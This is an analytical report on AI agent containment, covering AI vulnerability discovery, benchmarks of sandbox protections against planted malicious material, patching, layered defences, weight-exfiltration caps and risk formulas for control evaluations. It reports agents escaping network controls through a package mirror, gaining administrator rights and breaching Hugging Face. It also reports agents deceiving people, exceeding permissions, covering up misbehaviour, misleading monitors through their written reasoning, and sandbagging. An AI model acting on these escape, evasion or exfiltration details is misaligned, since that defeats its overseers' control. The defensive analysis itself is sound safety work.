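The clearest test of a model's effect came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tracked CVEs rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. Their number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

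Epoch AI did not conclude that the model was that much better at finding flaws. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so effort and ability rose together. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. To separate the effects of effort and ability, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

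The evidence for a jump was better in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Exploit development may matter as much as discovery for containment, because a confined agent has to use a flaw as well as notice it.

The software library curl gives a rare view of code that people had already searched intensively, including with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in the library, but four were false alarms and the other was of low severity. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. This suggests that few flaws were left to find, at least for that generation of tools. But Lbath and colleagues note that by October the same maintainer was describing a high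 volume of good reports, mostly of low or medium severity. curl may have been running short of serious flaws while many less serious ones remained.

Lbath and colleagues also surveyed what models have done on real software. They used AI agents to search more than 50,000 sources, then reviewed all 128 milestones in the resulting timeline. They conclude that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and repair flaws without human help once someone gave them a target. Independent firms later confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview. Openly downloadable models followed, and in October 2026 94.5% of the reports about one production codebase from a system built on DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

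These percentages measure how many of the model's reports were right. A model could be right every time and still miss most of the flaws present. No survey of real software can measure what share of the flaws a model finds, because nobody has a complete list to compare against.

AI's share of the 2026 rise is uncertain. Lbath and colleagues found 268 CVE records from 2025 that credit the discovery to an AI system, and 2,290 from January to October 2026. The difference is less than 5% of the overall increase. These counts are minimums, since most records don't name a tool. But credited AI findings stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026, so they grew at about the same pace as other records. Many people are probably using AI without saying so, and other factors, such as more reporting and more organisations issuing CVEs, are probably also driving the growth.

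### Catching up or a large supply

Lbath and colleagues ask whether flaws are sparse or plentiful, terms they take from the security writer Bruce Schneier. On the optimistic view, flaws are sparse and defenders are working through a backlog. Models can now examine code that no human had time to read, and reports will fall once they have covered it. On the pessimistic view, flaws are so plentiful that reports will keep rising with effort, and fixing flaws one at a time will not make most systems hard to break into. Reports would rise steeply at first on either view, so the rise itself can't settle the question.

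| Observation | If defenders are catching up | If the supply is large | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same search, repeated on the same code after fixes | Finds much less | Finds nearly as much | Not available for any major harness |
| Overlap between independent finders | Rises | Stays low | Individual cases, such as PHP |
| Severe flaws in old code | Become rare | Keep appearing | 6 to 11 times as many per month as in 2025 |
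| Share of reports rated high or critical | Falls | Holds steady | Rose from 46% to 56% |
| A stronger model on code already searched | Finds little | Finds much more | Little in curl in the spring, more reports by October |

The evidence on old code is the most informative. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out in the code they could date, but outside the Linux kernel they knew the age of only 2% to 3% of flaws. Most of the increase also followed the general rise in reports, and the same pattern would appear if defenders had only begun to clear a backlog.

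The severity figures suggest the same conclusion but are open to dispute. If mostly minor flaws were left to find, serious flaws should make up a smaller share of what researchers report. Lbath and colleagues found a larger share, including when they compared the same issuers and the same types of flaw, but Trend Micro writes that the critical share has roughly halved. Lbath and colleagues combine high and critical ratings, so both could be right if the number of high ratings rose quickly enough.

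Attacks are a less direct test. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that about 200 CVEs came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, a steady level despite the surge in CVEs. Defenders may be finding flaws that attackers would not have used. Attackers may also already have more flaws than they need, so extra ones make little difference to them. And finding a flaw reduces the stock of flaws only once someone fixes it. Most of the reports that AI projects have sent in bulk to outside maintainers have not yet led to a fix.

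The evidence so far suggests that widely used older software, such as the Linux kernel, still has many undiscovered flaws. Harnesses are harder to judge. OpenClaw's falling rate of discovery would fit a shrinking supply of flaws if search effort had stayed constant, but nobody measured the effort. Trail of Bits' virtual machine trial, described earlier, was a very small version of the repeated search in the table, and the agent kept succeeding even though the software was updated between rounds.

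On either reading, earlier systems were less secure than their advisories suggested at the time. A kernel flaw introduced in 2014 and reported in 2026 was present in every unpatched container host in between, including those that ran agents in 2025. Not every such flaw permits an escape, but an estimate of security based on the flaws known in 2025 would have missed all of them. An estimate based on the flaws known today has the same weakness, and how much that matters depends on how many flaws remain undiscovered.

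A laboratory could reduce that uncertainty for its own harness. It could give one model a fixed budget to search each release for flaws, record whether each flaw is in new or old code, and repeat the search after making fixes. If the number of flaws found in old code fell towards zero, the laboratory would have good evidence that the model could find few more there. It would need to repeat the test with each stronger model, preferably before putting that model inside the harness.

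## What hardening, layering and patching change

A harness with many past advisories may be safe today. Makers have fixed many of the flaws, and the public totals include both carefully built harnesses and ones with no sandbox. A laboratory that turns on every protection, updates quickly and puts several barriers between its agents and anything valuable could face far less risk than the record suggests. The published measurements support much of this argument, although some protections do very little.

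### What existing protections stop

HarnessSecurity-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark behind the earlier figures on automatic approval, also tested individual protections. Zhu and colleagues planted malicious material in the surroundings of 23 coding tasks, for example in a project's documentation, and left the user's request unchanged. The six harnesses attempted each task ten times per setting, for 2,500 trials in total. Where a harness allowed it, Zhu and colleagues compared results with the same protection on and off. Automatic checks counted how much of the legitimate work the agent finished and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred.

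| Protection | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task success, off | Task success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
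| Limits on outside tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Project trust setting | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Prompt injection filter | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The rows use different tasks and sometimes different harnesses, so they can't be used to rank the protections. For example, forbidding commands did better than allowing only listed ones, but it was tested against attacks that succeeded less often to begin with.

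Network isolation stopped nearly everything, but it also left a lot of work unfinished. Of the 162 checks that agents passed without isolation and failed with it, 161 involved a network connection, while work on local code was hardly affected. An operator could therefore isolate agents whose tasks don't need the network and lose almost no finished work. For the rest, somebody has to provide a controlled way out, which at OpenAI was the package mirror.

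A protection can also raise task success, because some of the attacks spoiled the work the user had asked for. The drop in task success under the project trust setting came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in an untrusted folder. The other four harnesses kept a perfect task score, and attack success among them fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

The averages don't show how much results differ between harnesses. Limits on file locations cut attack success in Codex from 100% to zero, but in Claude Code it stayed at 97.5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that makers should test whether an agent can reach a protected operation by another permitted route. Operators can't assume that similarly named settings offer the same protection in different products.

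These results support the defender's claim that a well-configured harness can be much safer than a carelessly configured one, but they are weaker evidence about containing a misaligned model. The agents in the benchmark were working on their assigned tasks and mostly came across the malicious material by accident, whereas a misaligned model would search for another route after a refusal. Residual rates near 50% would probably rise against such a model. The benchmark also changed one protection at a time, so it doesn't show how well several work together.

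### The race to install a fix

Once somebody reports a flaw, the maker has to write and release a fix, users have to hear about it, and each operator has to install it. In open-source software, the fix is public once it is released, and Segal and colleagues note that it may reveal the flaw before every user knows about it or has updated. Anyone who learns of the flaw this way can try to exploit it on systems where the fix has not yet been installed.

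Users now get warnings much sooner after a fix. In *X.js* (2026), a benchmark built from flaws in packages for the JavaScript system Node.js, the median gap between a fix and its advisory fell from 162 days for advisories up to 2018 to 64 days for those in 2021. Recent advisories typically follow within days. The share of advisories with no recorded fix fell from 70% up to 2018 to 6% in 2026.

Some warnings still arrive late. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) measured how long GitHub took to review an advisory after the first fixed version came out. The median was 28 days for advisories that GitHub imported from the US government's vulnerability database, while advisories that began on GitHub usually moved faster. Until the review, many users get no alert and so are unlikely to install the fix.

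Neither measurement includes the time operators then take to update. Even a diligent operator can fall behind. In the Trail of Bits trial, a fully updated computer still lacked fixes that were already public. Dinaburg now advises against running agents on older Linux distributions that receive fixes slowly.

The benefit of faster updates depends on what the model can do. In the earlier example, a harness acquired four usable flaws a year and each lasted six months. Suppose nobody knows about a flaw for the first five months, then it is published, and the operator installs the fix a month later. At any moment, there is about a 28% chance that the harness contains a published flaw that the operator has not fixed. If the operator installs each fix after a week instead, the chance falls to about 7%.

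That is a large gain against a model that relies on published flaws. If the model can find unknown flaws, the same improvement only lowers the chance that a way out exists from 86% to 83%, because each flaw goes unreported for most of the time it exists. Installing updates promptly would have closed the already public kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on July 19, but not the zero-days in the mirror.

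### Fixes that have to be repeated

The calculation also assumes that fixes work. Wang and colleagues found that 300 of the 529 flaws (56.7%) in their 2025 study had a fix available. They report that 8% of the fixes were ineffective and that 34 flaws recurred as a result.

Software for running agents seems to do worse. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues followed 221 flaws in 50 popular agent applications. When developers acted on a flaw, they took a median of 11 days and a mean of 30.3. But they had done nothing about 62 of the flaws (28.1%). They had tried to address the other 159, and Shen and colleagues judged that 116 of those (73.0%) could no longer be exploited in a correctly configured installation.

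Part of the difference from the 8% figure comes from what each study counts. Of the 43 failures Shen and colleagues count, 17 are cases in which the developer only published a warning or moved the risky code into an experimental package. Another 24 are filters that blocked some dangerous inputs and missed others. These filters alone make up 15% of the attempted repairs, so definitions don't explain the whole gap.

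More than half of the failed repairs involved tools that act on a model's output. These tools are hard to fix because they are meant to do whatever the task requires. The developers of MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, told someone who had reported one such flaw that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality". An agent has to test its programs by running them, and some legitimate programs delete files. A filter strict enough to be safe would block some of the product's normal work. Isolating the code removes the need to judge each command, but developers did this for only two of the flaws.

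Operators can't easily tell from a version number whether a repair has failed. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) examines fixes in four agent frameworks and confirms that one in PraisonAI was incomplete, which is also officially recognised. PraisonAI is heavily audited, and its advisories all listed a fixed version. The paper argues that neither a "patched" label nor a failed repeat of the original attack shows that the boundary holds on every path. It also cites a CrewAI flaw whose CVE record listed no fixed version.

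Patching is still worthwhile, because most repairs in both studies worked and an operator who skips them keeps every known flaw. But an estimate of containment shouldn't treat a patched flaw as certainly gone. It is safer to test the boundary again after an update, including by routes the original report didn't mention.

### Layers that fail together

Operators can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, so they rely on one barrier holding when another fails. If three layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand:

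0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the layers failing independently. If the same credential opens all three layers, and a layer fails only when an agent has obtained that credential, the layers always fail together. The chance of an escape is then one in ten, the same as with a single layer.

Most real systems fall in between. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each layer's failures, all three layers fail together about 1.1% of the time, which is 11 times the independent figure. If it accounts for half, the figure is about 5%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps. In the first case, it would lower the risk only from about 1.1% to 1.0%. Removing the shared cause would lower it to below 0.1%, even with three layers.

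OpenAI's mirror was a shared cause of this kind. On July 9 the outbound network controls blocked the agent, but it then bypassed them through the mirror.

The simple multiplication also assumes that an agent gets only one attempt at each layer. A reviewing model that misses a tenth of bad actions at random has about an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20. An agent may also defeat one layer, keep what it has gained and start on the next. Monitoring therefore does more than add another barrier, because it can end the run before the agent gets through the other layers, provided somebody acts on the alert.

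RAND (2024) used the number of independent layers as one measure of how well a company protects its model weights. Of its five security levels, the fourth requires four independent layers and the fifth, intended to withstand the most capable states, requires eight. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Eight layers around the main copy of a model don't protect a forgotten second copy on an ordinary server.

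### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face incident. In its August technical report, it wrote that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that controls for prevention, detection and response must be independent of one another. Its new design assumes that an agent may take over a machine, or a service the machine depends on, through a flaw nobody knew about.

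OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run inside virtual machines. Separate network restrictions apply at the sandbox and across the surrounding cluster, so an agent that gets past the sandbox's restrictions is still subject to the cluster's. OpenAI has also removed Artifactory from its research containers and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach, which addresses the shared cause directly.

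Outbound access is also narrower. High-risk work may not reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific purposes. Further controls should prevent an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network rules. The web service will need close attention because it is another component that many agents share. In May, agents in other research runs used OpenAI's earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face.

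OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly and check whether the protections still hold. A single check before launch isn't enough, because unrelated changes over several weeks can open a gap. In August, the company said its move towards continuous automated testing was unfinished.

The changes to monitoring address the decision on June 27 to let the run continue. OpenAI now monitors models' written reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

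OpenAI says that if this monitoring had existed in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it comes from a retrospective test on an incident OpenAI had already studied closely. The monitors also depend partly on models writing down what they are doing, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows that such reasoning can mislead a monitor.

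In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's research models were less than 1% as likely to attack infrastructure in the company's production version of Codex as in the plainer setup used for evaluations. This supports the view that the July incident is weak evidence about how ordinary customers' agents behave. But the production setup includes instructions to stay within bounds, which a misaligned model could ignore.

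### How much code an agent can attack

A sandbox's strength depends heavily on how much of the host's software the agent can interact with, because any of it may contain a flaw the agent can exploit.

| Type of sandbox | Host software the agent can attack | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Much of the host's kernel | Low: starts quickly and runs most development tools |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, the parts of the kernel that support it, and simulated devices such as network cards and displays | Moderate: starts more slowly and uses more memory |
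| Minimal virtual machine | The same parts of the kernel, a much smaller hypervisor and only a few devices | Higher: no ordinary desktop and fewer ways to share files or hardware |

A container exposes the most because it shares the host's kernel. Operators can block some kinds of requests to the kernel, but this may break tools that need them.

A full virtual machine exposes less code to attack, but convenience features such as a display, file transfer and a network connection each add more. In Dinaburg's trial, turning off the display removed the agent's access to one of the flaws it had found.

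Dinaburg also set the agent against Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine. The agent crashed the computer through kernel flaws that already had public fixes, but it did not escape. Dinaburg thinks it might have escaped with more time, but he still calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". One trial can't establish how much harder it is. The result fits the low CVE counts for such products, though few people may have looked for flaws in them.

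The crash shows that a minimal virtual machine still depends on the host's kernel, so it doesn't replace patching. It also doesn't protect anything the agent is allowed to reach, such as OpenAI's mirror.

How much usefulness an agent loses in a minimal virtual machine depends on its work. An agent that runs tests on a small library may lose none. One that has to operate a desktop program or use a graphics processor may not be able to work there, and its operator might be tempted to restore the features whose removal made the sandbox safer.

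### Limits on outgoing data

Weight exfiltration needs a separate estimate because a model's weights take longer to move than a password, which is only a few bytes and can leave through almost any gap. In 2024, RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives a size of hundreds of gigabytes or more.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total amount of data that can leave the servers that hold the weights. The cap could work even if an attacker had taken over those servers completely, and it is relatively simple to enforce. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever route they used. Because a cap doesn't depend on the defender knowing about the flaw, it is unusually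 valuable against zero-days.

The minimum time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the amount an intruder can send each day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed daily chance *p* that the defender notices. An intruder who needs *T* days then finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this to a file of 1,000 gigabytes with a 1% daily chance of detection.

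| Data an intruder can send per day | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time if the file is 16 times smaller | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 99% | 1.5 hours | Over 99% |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 37% | About 6 days | 94% |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 0.004% | About 63 days | 53% |

The last two columns cover the case where an intruder can shrink the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues estimate a reduction of 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days. They obtained the 16-fold result on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, so the figure for current models is uncertain. A company that sets a cap should still allow for a large reduction.

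The chance of detection matters as much as the cap. A cap that forces a theft to last 100 days achieves little if nobody would notice the theft in that time. The assumption of a constant daily chance of detection is only a simplification, because real monitoring may catch an intruder in the first hour or keep missing the same disguised traffic.

The cap on outbound data must be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. Suppose a service sends its customers 200 gigabytes of text a day. An intruder who took over all the capacity could move 1,000 gigabytes in five days, but customers would notice at once that they were getting no answers. An intruder who could use only 1% of it without being noticed would need 500 days to move the same amount. Splitting the service among ten sites, each with its own cap, would also slow an intruder who controlled only one of them.

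*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the same balance. The weights' size and the predictable kind of data a language model sends out help the defender, while the enormous number of legitimate requests helps the attacker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests tightening the cap by compressing ordinary text, which shrinks much more easily than weights do. It also proposes having the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. That could permit a very low cap, but customers might get worse answers.

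Experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and would do legitimate use great harm. Both could be right about different systems, since a research cluster with few users can accept a much lower cap than a popular public service.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the environments that held its weights. It described the control as experimental and expected to lower the limits until a theft would be very hard to complete before someone noticed. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing its models would take. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic by forcing it to work out how data was leaving its systems. The same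 report says employees who need access to the weights must get a second person's approval. The report excludes from its scope attacks by sophisticated insiders and by states that target the company specifically.

OpenAI's August plan includes monitoring how much data moves over approved connections, along with other ways to detect exfiltration. These measures can reveal a theft in progress, but they are weaker than a fixed cap on data volume if an intruder can interfere with the alerts or the people who receive them are slow to act.

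A cap protects very little apart from large files. Credentials, customers' documents and private code are small enough to leave under a limit that would delay the theft of a model's weights for years. RAND similarly noted in 2026 that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make a model work well, can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The Claude Cowork upload and most of what OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face would probably have fitted within a generous cap.

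The cap also has to cover every exit. It doesn't protect a second copy of the weights stored elsewhere or stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It also wouldn't prevent a rogue deployment on the company's own computers.

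## What control evaluations assume about the harness

The result of a control evaluation applies to real use only if the model cannot act outside the channels that the researchers included in the test, and if the logs, permissions and shutdown procedure work as described.

Both conditions failed at OpenAI in 2026. The package mirror gave agents an unplanned way to exchange messages, and a flaw in it later let them make themselves administrators. Operators can't assume their logs are reliable either. In an October post listed among its *Updates*, the evaluator METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical. Shutdown has a better record, since no model in the 2026 incidents is known to have kept running after its operators tried to stop it.

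### Where the assumption enters a risk report

A control result usually matters as one part of a larger argument about risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. The first four are mostly about the models themselves. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

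The fifth and sixth claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned anyway. Anthropic thinks it is "likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It thinks this is only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally.

The harness matters most for those two claims. An appendix describes monitoring of internal use, sandboxes, weight security, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. The four limitations that Anthropic lists for the main argument all concern the models, such as hidden skills or awareness of being tested. Limitations of the safeguards appear only in the appendix, so a reader of the main list could miss how much depends on secure sandboxes. Anthropic's April report made this dependence easier to see by giving separate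 overall assessments for alignment and for monitoring and security.

Some harms don't depend on a harness failure. Anthropic treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat, in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks. A perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the model would be acting through the channels it was given. The assumption of a sound harness matters more for escape, exfiltration and rogue deployments.

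### The argument for a discount

The argument against taking a control result at face value has three premises: the result holds only if the harness is sound, comparable harnesses have failed, and capable models can find such failures. If all three are true, an estimate of real risk should be higher than the measured figure.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and evaluators sometimes state it themselves. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR worded one claim to hold "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards" that Anthropic described.

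The second premise depends on which harnesses are comparable. Flaws in code editors are weak evidence about research clusters, but the laboratories' own systems provide closer evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations. Where those evaluations used Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

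Outside testers have also found weaknesses in the monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities in March. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises show that the labs' harnesses have faults, but they are weaker evidence that the faults would let a model escape, since a monitoring flaw may only hide what the model does inside the harness.

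The Hugging Face incident and Trail of Bits' virtual machine trial both support the third premise, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) qualifies it. The strongest internal models of early 2026 did best on work where they could easily check their progress, including finding vulnerabilities, and were significantly worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary. A model could therefore be good at finding a fault but bad at using it unnoticed.

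The argument also assumes, without stating it, that harm is more likely once the harness has failed. This is usually true, but a misconfiguration that exposes one extra folder of test data may make no difference. An evaluation can also overstate the risk, for example if the researchers give the attacker more help than a real model would have. The premises therefore justify some discount but don't show how large it should be.

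### Adding the two cases

The discount can be calculated by treating a sound harness and a failed one as separate cases and weighting the harm in each by how likely that case is:

total risk = P(harness holds) × P(harm if it holds) + P(harness fails) × P(harm if it fails)

A control evaluation estimates only the chance of harm if the harness holds. Suppose that figure is 1%. Suppose also that the harness has a 5% chance of failing, and that a failure leads to harm half the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

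0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0095 + 0.025 = 0.0345

The total risk is about 3.5%, more than three times the evaluation's 1%. Almost three-quarters of that risk comes from the case the evaluation left out.

| Chance that the harness fails | Risk from a sound harness | Risk from a failed harness | Total | Share from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00% | 0.05% | 1.05% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.50% | 1.49% | 34% |
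| 2% | 0.98% | 1.00% | 1.98% | 51% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 2.50% | 3.45% | 72% |
| 20% | 0.80% | 10.00% | 10.80% | 93% |

With these harm figures, the failure term is larger once the chance of failure passes about 2%. But in a system where a failure led to harm only 10% of the time, a 5% chance of failure would contribute a 0.5% chance of harm, and most of the risk would still come from cases where the harness is sound.

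In the same calculation, halving the chance that the harness fails reduces the total risk from 3.45% to 2.2%. Halving the risk inside a sound harness reduces it to about 3.0%, and even a perfect monitor that worked only while the harness was sound would leave 2.5%.

The chance of failure depends on the model as well as the software. The hypothetical harness described earlier had an 86% chance of containing a usable flaw. Against a model with a 6% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw if there was one, it would fail about 5% of the time. A more capable model could raise that figure even if the harness stayed the same.

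Both terms must also use the same unit of exposure. An analyst who has a 1% risk per run and a 5% chance of failure per year must convert one before combining them, and the conversion has to account for flaws that runs share.

### Four laboratories in early 2026

METR has come closest to assessing both cases at real companies. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.

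METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. It later specified that the agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or make it look finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

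The findings on opportunity are most relevant to control evaluations. Real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and attackers could disable or fool them. The METR researcher working inside Anthropic, standing in for an AI model, did so with modest effort. However, the monitors didn't cover the researcher's own notes and planning. METR thinks that monitors with access to these would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring in the same way because the monitors can read their reasoning. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the monitors had faults, but it overstates how easily a model could have exploited them.

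In the formula, METR's conclusion limits the estimated harm after a failure more than the estimated chance of one. Agents might have started something, but people could have stopped it. Stopping it depends on a company investigating and treating the investigation as urgent, but OpenAI let its run continue after the June 27 alert.

The assessment was also a pilot with limits. Companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their confidential information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and then left. METR let participants redact or anonymise confidential details, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, these limits are more likely to have hidden bad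 news than good, so the warning about small rogue deployments is more reliable than the reassurance about robust ones.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its findings about February and March are a poor guide to the models companies were using by the end of the year.

### Low risk because of limited ability

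In METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The main reason was again the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

They were much more critical of the argument than of the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

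The review was relatively lightweight, so it can't establish how good the safeguards are. But its reasoning implies that if a laboratory's risk is low because its models can't do much with a failure, that risk will rise as the models improve, even if the results of every control evaluation stay the same.

Suppose a harness has a 1% chance of failing against today's model, and a failure leads to harm 5% of the time. The failure term is then 0.05%. If a later model raises those figures to 5% and 50%, the term becomes 2.5%, 50 times larger. The risk inside a sound harness could stay at 1%, and a laboratory that tracked only that risk would miss this increase.

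Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security readers.

### Replies to the argument

Researchers need to state the condition openly, but doing so doesn't remove the need to discount the result. METR's wording about Opus 4.6 does state it, and a reader who keeps the condition in mind isn't misled. However, stating the condition doesn't show how likely it is to hold, and people can easily leave it out when they summarise the result. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. A claim that safeguards work "if the sandbox is sound" has the same problem unless the researchers define what counts as sound.

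Testing the infrastructure separately is better because it provides evidence about the missing term. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. It now also asks outside evaluators to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The test should run without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is instructed to stop and report if it escapes.

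A test in which the model never succeeds is reassuring only if it includes many attempts. The model would have to fail about 150 independent attempts, without a single success, to bring the upper limit on its success rate down to about 2%, where the two terms in the example are equal. Even then, the failures would be weaker evidence if the model was hiding its skill.

Separate testing also covers only the systems that someone thinks to include. In April, before its incidents came to light, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen security. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration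 of the test environment.

The reply that production harnesses differ from research ones is well supported for customer deployments. Anthropic's generally available models run with classifiers that block prohibited hacking, and OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack infrastructure in the production version of Codex than in the evaluation setup. Research harnesses are also changing. Internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time of its July incident, but Anthropic notes that it no longer is. The improved environments may therefore fail less often than past failures suggest.

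This reply is much weaker for laboratories' own use of their models, which is where the most capable systems run first. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Their statement doesn't show how common the problem is at any one company, but there is at least one specific case. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among Anthropic's August disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. An evaluation of the intended internal setup wouldn't apply to an agent started outside it.

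Another reply is that people may detect an escape before it does serious harm. The formula can account for this with a lower expected harm after a failure. If the 50% in the example assumes that nobody intervenes, and staff stop half of all escapes in time, the total falls from 3.45% to 2.2%. Staff would have to stop about 62% of escapes to make the failure term as small as the other term.

The evidence for such a high rate is poor. Detection took days to months in most of the 2026 incidents, although AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert. Anthropic has since deployed a classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help considerably, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate that an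 analyst could put into the formula.

Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier that the company had previously missed. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks rather than escapes, but it shows that a safeguard can fall short of its description for nearly a year. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real thinking, which would weaken any monitor that reads the reasoning.

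Detection helps most when it doesn't depend on the harness that has failed, as when a separate system monitors network traffic. It helps least against irreversible harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, because discovering the theft an hour later doesn't undo it. Anthropic's August report assesses irreversible threats separately.

### What to report about the harness

A control evaluation would be more useful if it described the harness in enough detail for readers to judge whether the result applies elsewhere.

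| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Match with real use | The versions and settings tested, and any differences from the harness in daily use |
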